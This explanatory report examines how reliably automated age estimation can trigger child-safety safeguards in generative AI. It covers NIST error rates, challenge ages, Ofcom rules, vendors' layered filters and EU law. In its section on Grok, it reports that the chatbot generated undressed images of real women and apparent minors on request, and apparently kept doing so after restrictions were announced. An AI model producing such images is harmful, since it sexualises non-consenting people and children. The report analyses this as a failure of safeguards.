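# How reliable automated age estimation is as a trigger for safeguards in generative models

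## How an age estimate switches a safeguard on

Automated age estimation uses software, called an age estimator, to judge a person's age from a photograph or video frame. The estimator returns an age, an age range or a decision that the person is over or under some limit. It does not establish who the person is. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) explain that face recognition compares two photographs to find out whether they show the same person, while an age estimator works on a single photograph, which its operator can then delete. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the evaluation and tests the estimators that developers send it.

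Shops that sell alcohol and websites with an age limit are familiar users of automated age estimation. Developers of generative models, which produce text, images or video on request, use it to choose which safety rules apply. In that role, the estimate is a trigger, meaning a measured signal that switches a safeguard on or off.

A user-side trigger depends on the age of the user, while a content-side trigger depends on the age of someone shown in an uploaded, generated or training image. A request can set off one without the other. For example, a 40-year-old who uploads a photograph of a child might set off only the content-side trigger, and a 15-year-old who asks for a portrait of an elderly king might set off only the user-side trigger.

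### Where an estimate can act

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, uses account behaviour to switch safeguards on and selfies mainly to switch them off, although a selfie is the most direct source for a user-side trigger. Software predicts from the account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including the general topics of conversation, the times of day when the account is active and how long it has existed. Elsewhere, OpenAI also mentions the user's stated age. A prediction of under 18 moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, which has no ads and reduces graphic violence; sexual, romantic or violent roleplay; viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour; and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or body shaming. An adult placed there by mistake can send a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country, to Persona,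 an outside verification company. ChatGPT removes the teen protections once Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older.

For uploaded images, some of the fullest descriptions concern Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app closed on 26 April 2026 and gives 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software call the model. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the first version used a classifier to predict whether an uploaded picture showed anyone under 18, and would not animate the picture if it did. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a more graded response, in which a potential minor in an upload led to stricter safety thresholds for every later video made from it. Separately, users whom OpenAI believed to be under 18 faced additional thresholds.

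A filter for violent or sexual content, for example, blocks a request when its score reaches a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. An age estimate that lowers the threshold can therefore change the outcome without blocking anything itself. The filter may allow a fight scene when the source photograph shows two adults but block it when the photograph shows a child.

Google lets customers partly control whether its models can depict children. For the video model Veo, Google rejects requests to depict children unless the customer has set the personGeneration parameter to "allow_all" and Google has put the project on an allowlist. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a similar setting for its image model Imagen, where "allow_all" permits people of any age and "allow_adult" permits only adults.

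A check on the generated image runs before the user sees it. Sora had output classifiers for several kinds of content, including minors, and could withhold a finished video when one of them fired. Google's documentation for Gemini image generation lists a "Child" filter with separate error codes for the prompt and the output image, so customers can tell which was blocked. Some developers use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and text, for all of the checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor of roughly this type, which reads the prompt, inspects any uploaded image and then checks the finished image against OpenAI's policies. The card doesn't mention a separate age estimator, so the monitor presumably makes any judgement about how old a depicted person looks.

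Unlike other safeguards, filtering the training data uses the age estimate before the model exists. When the estimator flags a picture as showing a child, the developer removes it from the dataset to limit what the model can draw. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain why a developer who wants a model to be incapable of producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM, a term that includes material generated or altered by AI) has to remove more than known CSAM. Image models can combine things they learned from separate pictures, so a model that has learned what children look like from family photographs and what sex looks like from adult pornography may put the two together. The developer therefore also has to remove either the children or the sexual content. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children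 because "person under 18" is a narrower and less ambiguous category than "sexually explicit conduct". Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two organisations that work on child safety and responsible technology, recommend removing children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content.

### From pixels to a decision

Mara, a hypothetical user, turned 17 this morning, so her chronological age, the time since her birth, is 17. Her apparent age is 19 or 20, which is what people tend to guess from photographs of her. Some people look older or younger than they are, as Hanaoka and colleagues note, and an estimator has only the pixels to work from.

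Suppose Mara signs up for an image generator that relaxes its limits on violent scenes for adults, and the service asks for a selfie. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) divides the process into four stages. First, a face detector finds her head in the frame. Next, a liveness check tests whether the camera is seeing a living person rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video. An estimation model then estimates her age from the pixels of her face, in this case as 19.5. Finally, a policy layer converts that estimate into a decision.

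With the threshold at 18, an estimate of 19.5 gives Mara, who is 17, the adult settings. To guard against such errors, operators commonly set a challenge age, T, above the legal age, L, and ask anyone whose estimate falls below T for stronger proof of age, such as an identity document. Where L is 18, Hanaoka and colleagues give 25 as a common value for T. With T at 25, Mara's estimate triggers this second check, her identity card shows her real age, and the limits stay on. An estimate of 25.2 would still have given her the adult settings. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, counts both liveness detection and a challenge age among the important steps in its guidance to online services.

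Some estimators also return a margin of error. Rijo gives the example of an estimate of 25 with a margin of two years, which places the person between 23 and 27. An operator then has to choose whether to apply the rule to the middle of that range or to its lower end.

Now suppose a friend uploads Mara's photograph to a video generator. Liveness detection does not help, because the service is designed to accept photographs. A second check is also hard to arrange, because the person in the picture is often not the user and may not know about the upload. The developer may therefore have to rely on the estimate alone. If the developer has set the threshold at 18, the same estimate of 19.5 classifies Mara as an adult, and the stricter rules for minors stay off.

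A picture of several people needs a further rule to combine their ages. When Creţu and colleagues tested face-based estimators as filters for training data, they counted an image as showing a child if the youngest detected face was estimated to be under 18. If Mara's nine-year-old cousin were beside her, this rule would almost certainly remove the photograph, whatever Mara's own estimate. The researchers also combined detectors, for instance one that examines the image and one that searches its caption for words such as "toddler", and removed the picture if either detected a child. This catches more images of children than either detector alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

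A generated picture of a girl who resembles Mara can go through the same estimation and threshold. But the girl in the picture has no birth date, so she has only an apparent age unless the prompt or a caption states one.

### Face, body or question

The estimator in Mara's selfie check uses only the face. Its developer trained a neural network on photographs of people whose ages are known so that it can estimate the age of a new face. A regression model outputs a point on a continuous scale, such as 19.5, while a classification model assigns the face to one of a set of ages or age bands. Some products give no age and return only a yes or no on whether the person is above a limit, which NIST calls age verification to distinguish it from age estimation. Rijo notes, however, that five of the six developers in NIST's first published round built the yes/no function by estimating an age first and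 comparing it with the limit.

A face-based age estimator may not detect a child who has turned away from the camera or whose head is outside the frame, and a rule based on the youngest face then has no face to act on. One way to address this is to estimate age from the face and body together. MiVOLO, one of the systems that Creţu and colleagues tested, has a version that detects faces and bodies, then predicts an age for each person it finds. Limb proportions and height relative to other people can provide information about age that a small or blurred face does not.

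With a vision-language model, the developer supplies an image and a written question and reads the answer, without having to build in a detector or a scale of ages. Creţu and colleagues tested two versions of the question on LLaVA, an openly available model. One asked whether the image contains a child, and the other first defined what a child is. In further versions, they also supplied the caption and told the model either that it could use it or that it must. Because the answer is a yes or no rather than an age, the developer cannot gain a margin simply by moving the threshold from 18 to 25, but can reword the question, for example to ask whether anyone in the picture could be under 25.

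### Counting the errors

To count errors, testers need to know the right answers. NIST takes them from official records, since its photographs come from visa applications, border crossings, immigration offices and arrests, with at least a year of birth for each person and sometimes a full date. Pictures from the web seldom include this information. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) therefore provides 10,000 captioned images that annotators labelled by hand. Creţu and colleagues used this dataset for part of their tests and left out the images on which the annotators had disagreed. In such a test, the right answer is the person's apparent age, as human viewers judge it.

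Testers also have to decide what counts as a child. Creţu and colleagues include paintings, digital art and pictures that show only part of a child's body, because a model can learn a child's shape from a sculpture as well as from a photograph. OpenAI's policy for Sora was to reject uploads showing realistic children but allow non-sexual cartoons and sketches of them. OpenAI therefore counted it as a mistake when the classifier flagged a cartoon child, though the same flag would be correct for Creţu and colleagues' purpose.

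The usual summary of an estimator's accuracy is the mean absolute error, or MAE, the average distance in years between estimated and true age. For N images with true ages a and estimated ages â,

MAE = (|â₁ − a₁| + |â₂ − a₂| + … + |â_N − a_N|) / N

If three photographs of Mara, who is 17, yield estimates of 19.5, 16 and 18, the errors are 2.5, 1 and 1 years, and the MAE is 1.5 years. The MAE ignores whether each error is an overestimate or an underestimate. As Hanaoka and colleagues point out, this makes it a poor guide to how a trigger behaves, because it does not show how many of the errors are large overestimates. With a threshold of 18, the estimate of 16 does no harm in Mara's case, but the estimates of 18 and 19.5 both leave the safeguard off.

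A trigger can go wrong in two ways, and the literature has tangled their names. NIST thinks of a gate that admits people who are old enough, so a "positive" is a person whom the gate lets through, and a false positive is someone under the legal age whose estimate reaches the challenge age. Papers on detecting children are looking for children, so a "positive" is a child, and a false positive is an image without a child that the detector flags as containing one. OpenAI used the term in this sense too when it promised to reduce the false positives of Sora's classifier. A "low false positive rate" thus means few minors slipping through in one body of work and few adults stopped in the other. Names that describe the mistake itself remove the ambiguity:

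| What happened | NIST's term | Term in papers on detecting children |
|---|---|---|
| Missed minor: the system treats a person under 18, real or depicted, as an adult | False positive | False negative |
| Wrongly flagged adult: the system treats an adult, real or depicted, as a minor | False negative | False positive |

With a challenge age in place, an adult can be wrongly flagged even when the estimate is perfect. If Mara's brother is 20 and the estimator returns exactly 20, he still has to show his identity card when the challenge age is 25. Hanaoka and colleagues count him among the errors. They reject the argument that adults just over the limit should expect some inconvenience, on the grounds that the challenge exists only because the technology is imperfect.

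How many mistakes of each kind a service makes also depends on the base rate, the share of minors among the people or images it checks. A hypothetical estimator might miss one minor in ten and wrongly flag one adult in ten. Among 1,000 users of whom 500 are minors, it would catch 450 minors, miss 50 and flag 50 adults. Among 1,000 users of whom 20 are minors, it would catch 18, miss 2 and flag 98 adults. The estimator is equally accurate in both groups, but nine in ten of its flags are correct in the first group and fewer than one in six in the second.

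## The case for using age estimates as a trigger

The case for estimating users' ages rests on a threshold well above 18 and a second check that lets adults correct a mistake. People in pictures can rarely show an identity card, so the case for estimating their ages depends on other safeguards that examine the same request. With those in place, a wrong estimate need not decide the outcome alone. Neither case requires software that can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

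### A margin above 18

Hanaoka and colleagues assume that estimates will be wrong. When NIST ran its first six algorithms on a phone video of a 58-year-old staff member, the estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that a service with an age limit should keep false positives low, which in NIST's usage are minors estimated to be over the limit. If the threshold is 18, a seven-year overestimate makes no difference for a 45-year-old but switches the safeguards off for a 17-year-old.

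Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) shows how to set a threshold that allows for an error of that size. If tests reveal a significant risk that an estimator will be seven years out for a 17-year-old, it could put that person's age at 24, so Ofcom adds eight years to 17 to get a challenge age of 25. Anyone estimated to be under 25 then faces a second check, which could use a method that is more accurate for their age group. A service with a more accurate estimator could therefore justify a smaller margin.

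The same threshold gives younger children more protection, because the estimator has to make a bigger mistake to miss them. With a challenge age of 25, it must overestimate the age of someone about to turn 18 by more than seven years, but the age of any 14-year-old by more than ten. Hanaoka and colleagues reported results in August 2025 that follow this pattern. The algorithm that made this mistake least often with 17-year-olds, from the French company Idemia, estimated that 1.9% of them were 25 or over, compared with 0.1% of 14-year-olds. The weakest algorithm on the list put 52% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over, so the argument holds only for a service that chooses its estimator well. Immigration offices took the photographs behind these figures with dedicated cameras and lighting, and the error rates rose on poorer pictures.

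Defenders can also point to steady improvement. The lowest rate in NIST's test with a challenge age of 25 was 4.7% in the first round of results in 2024, according to *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* in the trade publication Biometric Update. By May 2026 it was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to the same publication's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

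### What the second check adds

A margin alone would wrongly restrict many young adults. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated what share of adults each algorithm would stop if every age from 18 to 71 were equally common among users. With a challenge age of 25, the same Idemia algorithm would stop 14% of adults, all of whom would keep the settings meant for minors unless there was a second check.

A little algebra shows how the two stages divide the work. Let m be the share of minors whom the estimator puts at or above the challenge age, and s the share of the remaining minors who get through the second check anyway, perhaps with an older sibling's card. Let f be the share of adults whom the estimator puts below the challenge age, and r the share of those adults who cannot or will not complete the second check. Then

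minors who end up with adult settings = m + (1 − m) × s

adults who end up with minors' settings = f × r

For 17-year-olds and the Idemia algorithm, m is 1.9% and f is 14%. If, for illustration, s is 2% and r is 10%, then 3.9% of 17-year-olds get adult settings and 1.4% of adults are left with the minors' settings. The second check cuts the number of wrongly flagged adults to a tenth, but it roughly doubles the number of missed minors. Nearly every 17-year-old now reaches the second check, so almost all of its 2% error rate is added to the original 1.9%.

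So a service needs all four numbers to know how its whole process performs, and NIST's test provides only two. NIST says in a set of slides that the evaluation does not cover liveness checks, attack detection or fallback methods.

Most adults in this scheme never show a document. In the Idemia example, 86% of them pass with only a photograph, which the service can delete immediately. If everyone had to prove their age, all of them would have to provide identity documents or bank details. NIST describes age estimation as a potential way to control access "without compromising privacy". Patrick Grother, who leads biometric testing there, told an industry summit in 2024 that the method is potentially as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document, Biometric Update reported. NIST itself makes no recommendation on whether the software is fit for any particular use.

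### Ofcom's list of methods

British regulation gives the user-side argument some official support. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services that allow pornography must use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom's *Age checks to protect children online* (2025), the January announcement that accompanied the guidance, includes certain generative AI tools among the services that publish their own pornographic content. Ofcom told those services to begin introducing checks immediately.

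Ofcom names seven kinds of check that it considers capable of meeting the standard, and leaves the list open to additions:

| Method | Evidence of age |
|---|---|
| Open banking | With the user's consent, a bank confirms whether the user is over 18 |
| Photo-ID matching | An identity document, which the service compares with a picture of the user taken during the upload |
| Facial age estimation | The features of the user's face |
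| Mobile network checks | Whether the phone operator has lifted the filter that keeps children off adult websites |
| Credit card checks | A bank's approval of a card that only adults can hold in the UK |
| Email-based age estimation | The other online services where the user has given the same email address |
| Digital identity services | An age or adult status that the user has already proved and stored, for instance in a digital wallet |

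Facial and email-based estimation infer the user's age, while most other methods use a record that a bank, phone company or government already holds. Ofcom therefore says that any service relying on estimation should also set a challenge age. It does not accept a self-declared date of birth, a tick box, a debit card or a line in the terms of service as an age check.

For many services, the realistic alternative to an age estimate has been a tick box. In Ofcom's announcement, its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said that companies with minimal checks had in effect been treating every user as an adult. Even a mediocre estimator catches minors whom those checks missed.

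Ofcom's list approves facial estimation in principle, but using it doesn't guarantee that a service complies. Ofcom expects the service to show that its whole age-checking process, not only the method, is accurate in laboratory tests, robust in real conditions, reliable and fair. Robustness covers poor lighting and tricks that children can easily use, such as holding up a photograph of an adult. Fairness includes comparing error rates across groups such as race and sex. Ofcom chose not to set a minimum accuracy, such as 99%, for now. It was also considering access to websites, and deciding whether to let someone into a pornography site is simpler than deciding how to adjust what a model may draw.

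### Safer settings first, proof later

OpenAI has adapted the idea for ChatGPT, a product that it wants teenagers to keep using. ChatGPT first estimates a user's age from account behaviour, and a selfie or identity document serves as the second check. In January 2026 OpenAI added a rule that applies the safer settings when it is not confident of someone's age or lacks information. The rule works like a challenge age, because it protects users whose age is uncertain and leaves the adults among them to correct the mistake.

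Such a rule is easier to defend when mistakes do little harm. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor keeps the account and can go on using it with the teen protections without proving their age. OpenAI sends an email and a prompt offering verification, and stops predicting the user's age once they have verified it. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. Where verification is available, users who don't want their behaviour analysed can prove their age in advance and opt out of the prediction.

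However, this correction mostly helps adults wrongly flagged as minors, who have a reason to complain. A 16-year-old misclassified as an adult has no such reason, and no second check follows. OpenAI partly compensates by repeating the prediction, so an account can lose its adult settings if the user's behaviour starts to look like a teenager's. A service that estimates age only once, from a selfie at sign-up, can't correct such errors later unless it repeats the check, which Ofcom suggests services consider doing.

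For some young adults, the second check may be only another estimate. Where Persona accepts a selfie alone, a 19-year-old who looks 17 may fail that check and have to find a document. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect", but its help page gives neither an error rate nor a challenge age. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* nevertheless asks policymakers to require "proportionate safeguards and privacy-preserving age assurance" from AI providers.

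### Apparent age as one signal among several

A developer who checks pictures can rarely arrange a second check, but can examine the request in several ways and block it if any of them finds a problem. Many harmful requests then fail regardless of the age estimate. For instance, OpenAI's image tests treat sexual content as a separate category of violation, so a filter can block an explicit picture whether the person looks 16 or 26.

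ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, uses several layers of safeguards. A language model first screens the prompt and refuses requests that break the rules, then a monitor checks inputs and finished images. OpenAI also lists a combined analysis of the prompt and any uploaded picture, meant to catch malicious edits. It did not list this analysis for Images 2.0 in April.

Analyzing the image and the instruction together matters for age because each can look harmless by itself. A school portrait of a 14-year-old is an ordinary upload, and an instruction to change someone's clothes to swimwear may be acceptable when the picture shows an adult. A system has grounds to refuse only if it considers both and estimates the person's age. An estimate may also make other filters stricter, as it did in Sora 2. An adult who is wrongly flagged then loses only the requests that the stricter filters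 block and the standard ones allow.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to work out how much an extra layer helps. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its policy, and in the model's standard mode these yielded 3,112 images. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of them broke the policy. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 the image layer and the prompt layer would each have caught. It did the same for the thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before drawing.

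| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Image layer catches | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt layer catches | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Prompt layer catches after image layer misses | 60 | 49 |
| At least one layer catches | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Expected if the layers failed independently | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| Both layers miss | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

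In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 violating images. The prompt layer caught 60 of these, more than two thirds, and missed the other 27. If the layers had failed independently, both would have missed about 2.9% of violating images (the product of their miss rates, 12.7% × 22.8%). That is about 20 images, seven fewer than OpenAI found. Images that escaped the image layer were thus somewhat more likely to escape the prompt layer too, although with numbers this small, chance may account for some of the gap.

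In thinking mode the layers failed almost independently, but each was weaker than in standard mode, so together they missed a much larger share of the violating images. OpenAI says it trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, which left far fewer violating images to catch. They made up 6.7% of the images generated, compared with 22.0% in standard mode, and perhaps those that remained were subtler. The share of all generated images that got past both layers was about the same in the two modes, at 0.9% and 0.8%.

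How much layering helps depends on whether the layers use different information. If a prompt mentions a schoolgirl, the prompt layer can act even when the face in the image looks 20. If the prompt asks for "a young woman" and the model draws someone who looks 16, only the image layer can catch it. The prompt layer probably helps least with borderline ages, so the average benefit of layering across all kinds of harm may overstate the protection at those ages.

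Neither system card settles the point, because neither gives a separate rate for minors. The Images 2.0 figures combine all of OpenAI's harm categories. The Images 2.5 figures are split into nine categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm, but none of them is specific to minors. With both releases, OpenAI mentioned additional evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors" but did not publish the results, though it had published a test of the under-18 classifier in the first Sora.

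The Images 2.5 results suggest that the stack remains effective as the models improve. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts, the Sunburst version of the model would have shown users an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts and the Flare version for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. (These are shares of all prompts, so the 1.64% is not comparable with the 3.9% of violating images in the earlier test.) For sexual content, the rate was 0.52% with Sunburst and 2.07% with Images 2.0, which would match one and four images out of 193 prompts. OpenAI reports that none of these differences is statistically significant.

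The law makes better evidence hard to get. Creating or possessing CSAM is a crime in the United States, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that this prevents developers from using even simulated material to test their models. A company can't have its model try to generate CSAM and count how many images its filters catch. It has to test the parts separately, for instance age estimation on innocent pictures and sexual content detection on pictures of adults, and infer how they would work together.

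### How other systems use age, or avoid it

Some tools against CSAM don't need to estimate age. The best established is hash matching, in which software reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It still works when someone has resized or compressed the picture. But a newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list, so developers add classifiers that look for uncatalogued material. OpenAI checks uploads with hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, and people review the content when a classifier flags possible abuse.

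Runway, which makes video generators, describes a similar arrangement but doesn't mention an age estimator. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026), the company checks all user uploads against databases of known CSAM and uses a classifier to detect new material. It runs other classifiers to detect attempts to create CSAM, and staff review whatever these checks flag. In 2025 it sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Runway also filters sexual content involving adults as well as minors out of its training data, which largely avoids the need to judge who looks under 18.

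Runway's classifiers may well respond to signs of youth, since any software that separates child abuse from adult pornography has to. But according to its public account, the company does not act on age alone. This fits the content-side argument, in which youth counts as evidence of harm only together with something else.

Google's developer settings, by contrast, make age decisive in some cases. If a customer allows only adults, even a harmless picture of a child at a birthday party is blocked. Google Cloud lists two other filters. One blocks any person or face that the customer's settings do not permit, which removes the need to judge age. The other applies to photorealistic depictions of celebrities or children that violate Google's safety policies, so a child's apparent age is only part of what the filter has to assess.

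Smaller developers who build on someone else's model have to assemble these signals themselves, and the available tools don't always cover what their names suggest. OpenAI's Moderation API accepts text and images and has a category called "sexual/minors", but OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns that this category works only on text and that the API is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. The API therefore won't flag a generated image in that category, however young the person shown looks.

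## The case against relying on age estimates

Some critics consider age estimation too inaccurate, or too invasive of people's privacy, to trigger safeguards. Others want safeguards that apply at every age, so that nobody's age has to be estimated. Better software could answer much of the first objection, but the second would stand as long as estimators made any mistakes.

### Low assurance at a high price

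Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, compare four ways of handling age online: checking documents or official records, estimating age from a face or voice, inferring it from behaviour, and leaving the decision to parents. They rate the assurance from document checks as high but from estimation as only "low-medium", mainly because estimates tend to be worst for teenagers and young adults, the groups it is most important to tell apart. Citing NIST's 2024 tests, they report that even the best algorithms had a mean absolute error of about three to five years for teenagers. Every algorithm placed fewer than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age.

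NIST has published better results since then, and a challenge age compensates for many errors of that size. The low rating matters more for uploaded pictures, which usually get no second check. Lueks and colleagues assess only checks on users, so they do not make this point.

Age limits below 18 are harder still. Lueks and colleagues quote a British regulator's 2024 remark that tools which scan faces "don't work very well on children", taken from a trade-press article about a dispute between Ofcom and Yoti, a company that sells such tools. Ofcom has since accepted facial estimation for pornography sites. The two positions are compatible because such a site can set its challenge age well above 18. A chatbot with separate settings for 12-year-olds and 15-year-olds has much less room for a margin. If it added seven years to a limit of 13, it would send most teenagers to a second check, and many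 of them have no document to show. Germany requires people to hold an identity document only from the age of 16. In the United States, an industry group cited by Lueks and colleagues estimates that 60% of people aged 15 to 19 have no driving licence or similar photo ID.

The second check also increases the privacy risk, since an adult who fails a face scan may then have to hand over an identity card too. Lueks and colleagues disagree with defenders who call a selfie private because the service can delete it at once. They argue that a face is highly sensitive data and that the company checking it usually did not have the picture before. Outsiders usually cannot verify the software or the audits meant to reassure them. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, reports that digital-rights groups also worry that age data could be "leaked, hacked, or misused".

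Critics also expect the checks to spread. Ortutay reports that, under its settlement with 48 US states, Meta will check the ages of a user's friends after removing that user for being under 13. Lueks and colleagues argue that a website without accounts must either repeat the check at every visit or push people to register, which makes them easier to track. They add that lawmakers could extend age limits to information about reproductive health or gender identity, and that once people are used to proving their age, a government could use the same tools to check nationality or residence status.

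The public may be less comfortable with face scans than with identity cards. In a 2024 Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, two thirds of adults were comfortable with showing an identity card to prove their age, but only about 38% were comfortable with sharing a face scan or voice print. People are less willing to prove their age when the request is concrete. In a British poll, only 37% said they would show proof of age to use social media. Lueks and colleagues warn that such answers may not predict what people do.

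Lueks and colleagues argue that a strict age check may add a great deal of intrusion and little protection, because a virtual private network, which makes a device appear to be in another country, can defeat it as easily as a lenient one. They prefer parental controls first, then checks that run entirely on the user's device, and then digital wallets. A well-designed wallet can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website receives proof that the user is over 18 but not the date of birth, and the wallet's issuer does not learn which website requested the proof. Where criminal law forbids giving something to minors, as with online pornography, they consider such a wallet the minimum.

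Their second preference includes estimating age from a face on the user's own phone, so they do not reject estimation outright. Much of their objection concerns where the picture is sent. By their criteria, OpenAI's prediction of age from account behaviour would be acceptable because OpenAI does the analysis itself, but sending a selfie to Persona probably would not be.

### Safeguards that ignore age

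None of these alternatives helps someone in a photograph. Mara, the hypothetical 17-year-old whose face yields an estimate of 19.5, cannot present a digital wallet when somebody else uploads her picture. If that person asks an image editor to undress her, an editor that refuses only sexual images of minors will allow the request because the estimate is wrong. An editor that refuses to sexualise any real person will reject it regardless of her age.

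The advantage is easy to express. Let m be the share of photographs of minors that the estimator classifies as adults, and e the share of forbidden requests that slip past the content filter. Then the share of attempts to sexualise a minor that succeed is

m + (1 − m) × e, if the service allows sexual edits of adults

e, if the service allows no sexual edits of real people

OpenAI tested Sora 2's output filters on adversarial prompts for nudity or sexual content that used an adult's likeness. The filters blocked 98.4% of the unsafe videos and let through 97.6% of the harmless ones, which gives a rough miss rate of 1.6%. If an age estimator missed a hypothetical 10% of minors, 11.4% of attempts to make such videos of minors would succeed under a rule that applies the filters only when the estimator detects a minor, compared with 1.6% under a rule that always applies them. A more accurate estimator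 would narrow the gap, but would close it only if it missed no minors.

A rule against sexualising real people still requires software to recognise sexual content in images. If the service allows sexual images of fictional adults, the software must also decide whether the person shown is real, and a photograph of a real woman can look like a generated portrait of a fictional one.

OpenAI reduced this problem at Sora 2's launch by restricting uploads that showed a photorealistic person and not supporting video-to-video generation. It also blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through cameo, a feature that let users control the use of their likeness. OpenAI therefore didn't have to trust an uploader's word that the person shown had given permission.

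Even so, OpenAI kept its stricter thresholds for videos made from an upload that might show a minor, and applied them to cameo too. A 16-year-old can agree to appear in a friend's video, and OpenAI presumably wanted that video to be milder than one showing two adults.

Anthropic avoids more of the problem because its model Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video, according to the company's *Child safety guidance for developers*. Nobody has to judge the age of a person in one. Age still matters in text, because Anthropic forbids sexualising minors in any context, including fiction and roleplay. But a story often gives a character's age or school year, so a model can read it instead of guessing from a face. Anthropic also restricts its consumer services to people aged 18 or over, so it still needs a way to keep minors from signing up.

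### What happened with Grok

In late 2025, users of the social platform X prompted its built-in chatbot, xAI's Grok, to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Grok produced photorealistic images, and large numbers of them appeared on X. The non-profit AI Forensics later found apparent minors among the people shown.

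X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account warned at the start of January 2026 that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The threat might deter some people, but it does nothing for the person pictured until after the image exists.

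On 5 January, Ofcom (2026) asked X to explain by 9 January how it was protecting people in the UK. X met the deadline, and xAI responded separately the same day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images of people. As Ofcom described them, the measures were not limited to images of children.

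Grok's restrictions on sexualised images may not have worked reliably. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still produced such images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented. The article doesn't date the tests, so they may predate later fixes. A rule that ignores age can still fail for reasons other than a wrong age estimate, but an age estimator would not have protected the adults in those pictures either.

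British law put more emphasis on users' age than the complaints did. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X but only some of those that a chatbot makes for a single user. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but it could consider whether xAI was breaking the rule that services publishing pornography must keep children out. That rule concerns the user's age, and an adult who passes an age check can still use a photograph of a stranger to generate an image of them undressed.

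The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, opened one on 3 February. Later that month, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

In the 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom said it had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without proof of age could reach pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed the gap, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. Ofcom stopped examining X's duties to protect children from harmful content and made no finding on them. The investigation remains open and now concentrates on illegal content, including intimate images of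 adults and CSAM. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that undress people without their consent and systems that generate CSAM. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both prohibitions. The first, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), does not mention age and covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent.

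The second prohibition does depend on age. It uses the definition of child abuse material in a 2011 directive, which treats anyone under 18 as a child and also covers people who appear to be children. A developer therefore can't avoid the prohibition by arguing that a generated person has no date of birth.

The two prohibitions divide requests for realistic sexual images as follows:

| Person shown | Prohibition | Does age matter? |
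|---|---|---|
| Real, identifiable adult who has not consented | Non-consensual intimate material | No |
| Real, identifiable adult who has given explicit consent | Neither | Yes, the person must be an adult |
| Real child | CSAM | Yes, but a refusal to sexualise any real person would also cover the child |
| Fictional adult | Neither | Yes, the person must not appear to be a child |
| Fictional child | CSAM | Yes, and only apparent age is available |

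A developer that refuses all sexual images can comply without estimating anyone's age. One that permits pornography with fictional adults has to distinguish between the last two rows, which differ mainly in apparent age. Allowing sexual images of consenting adults raises a further difficulty, because software cannot verify consent or actual age from a photograph.

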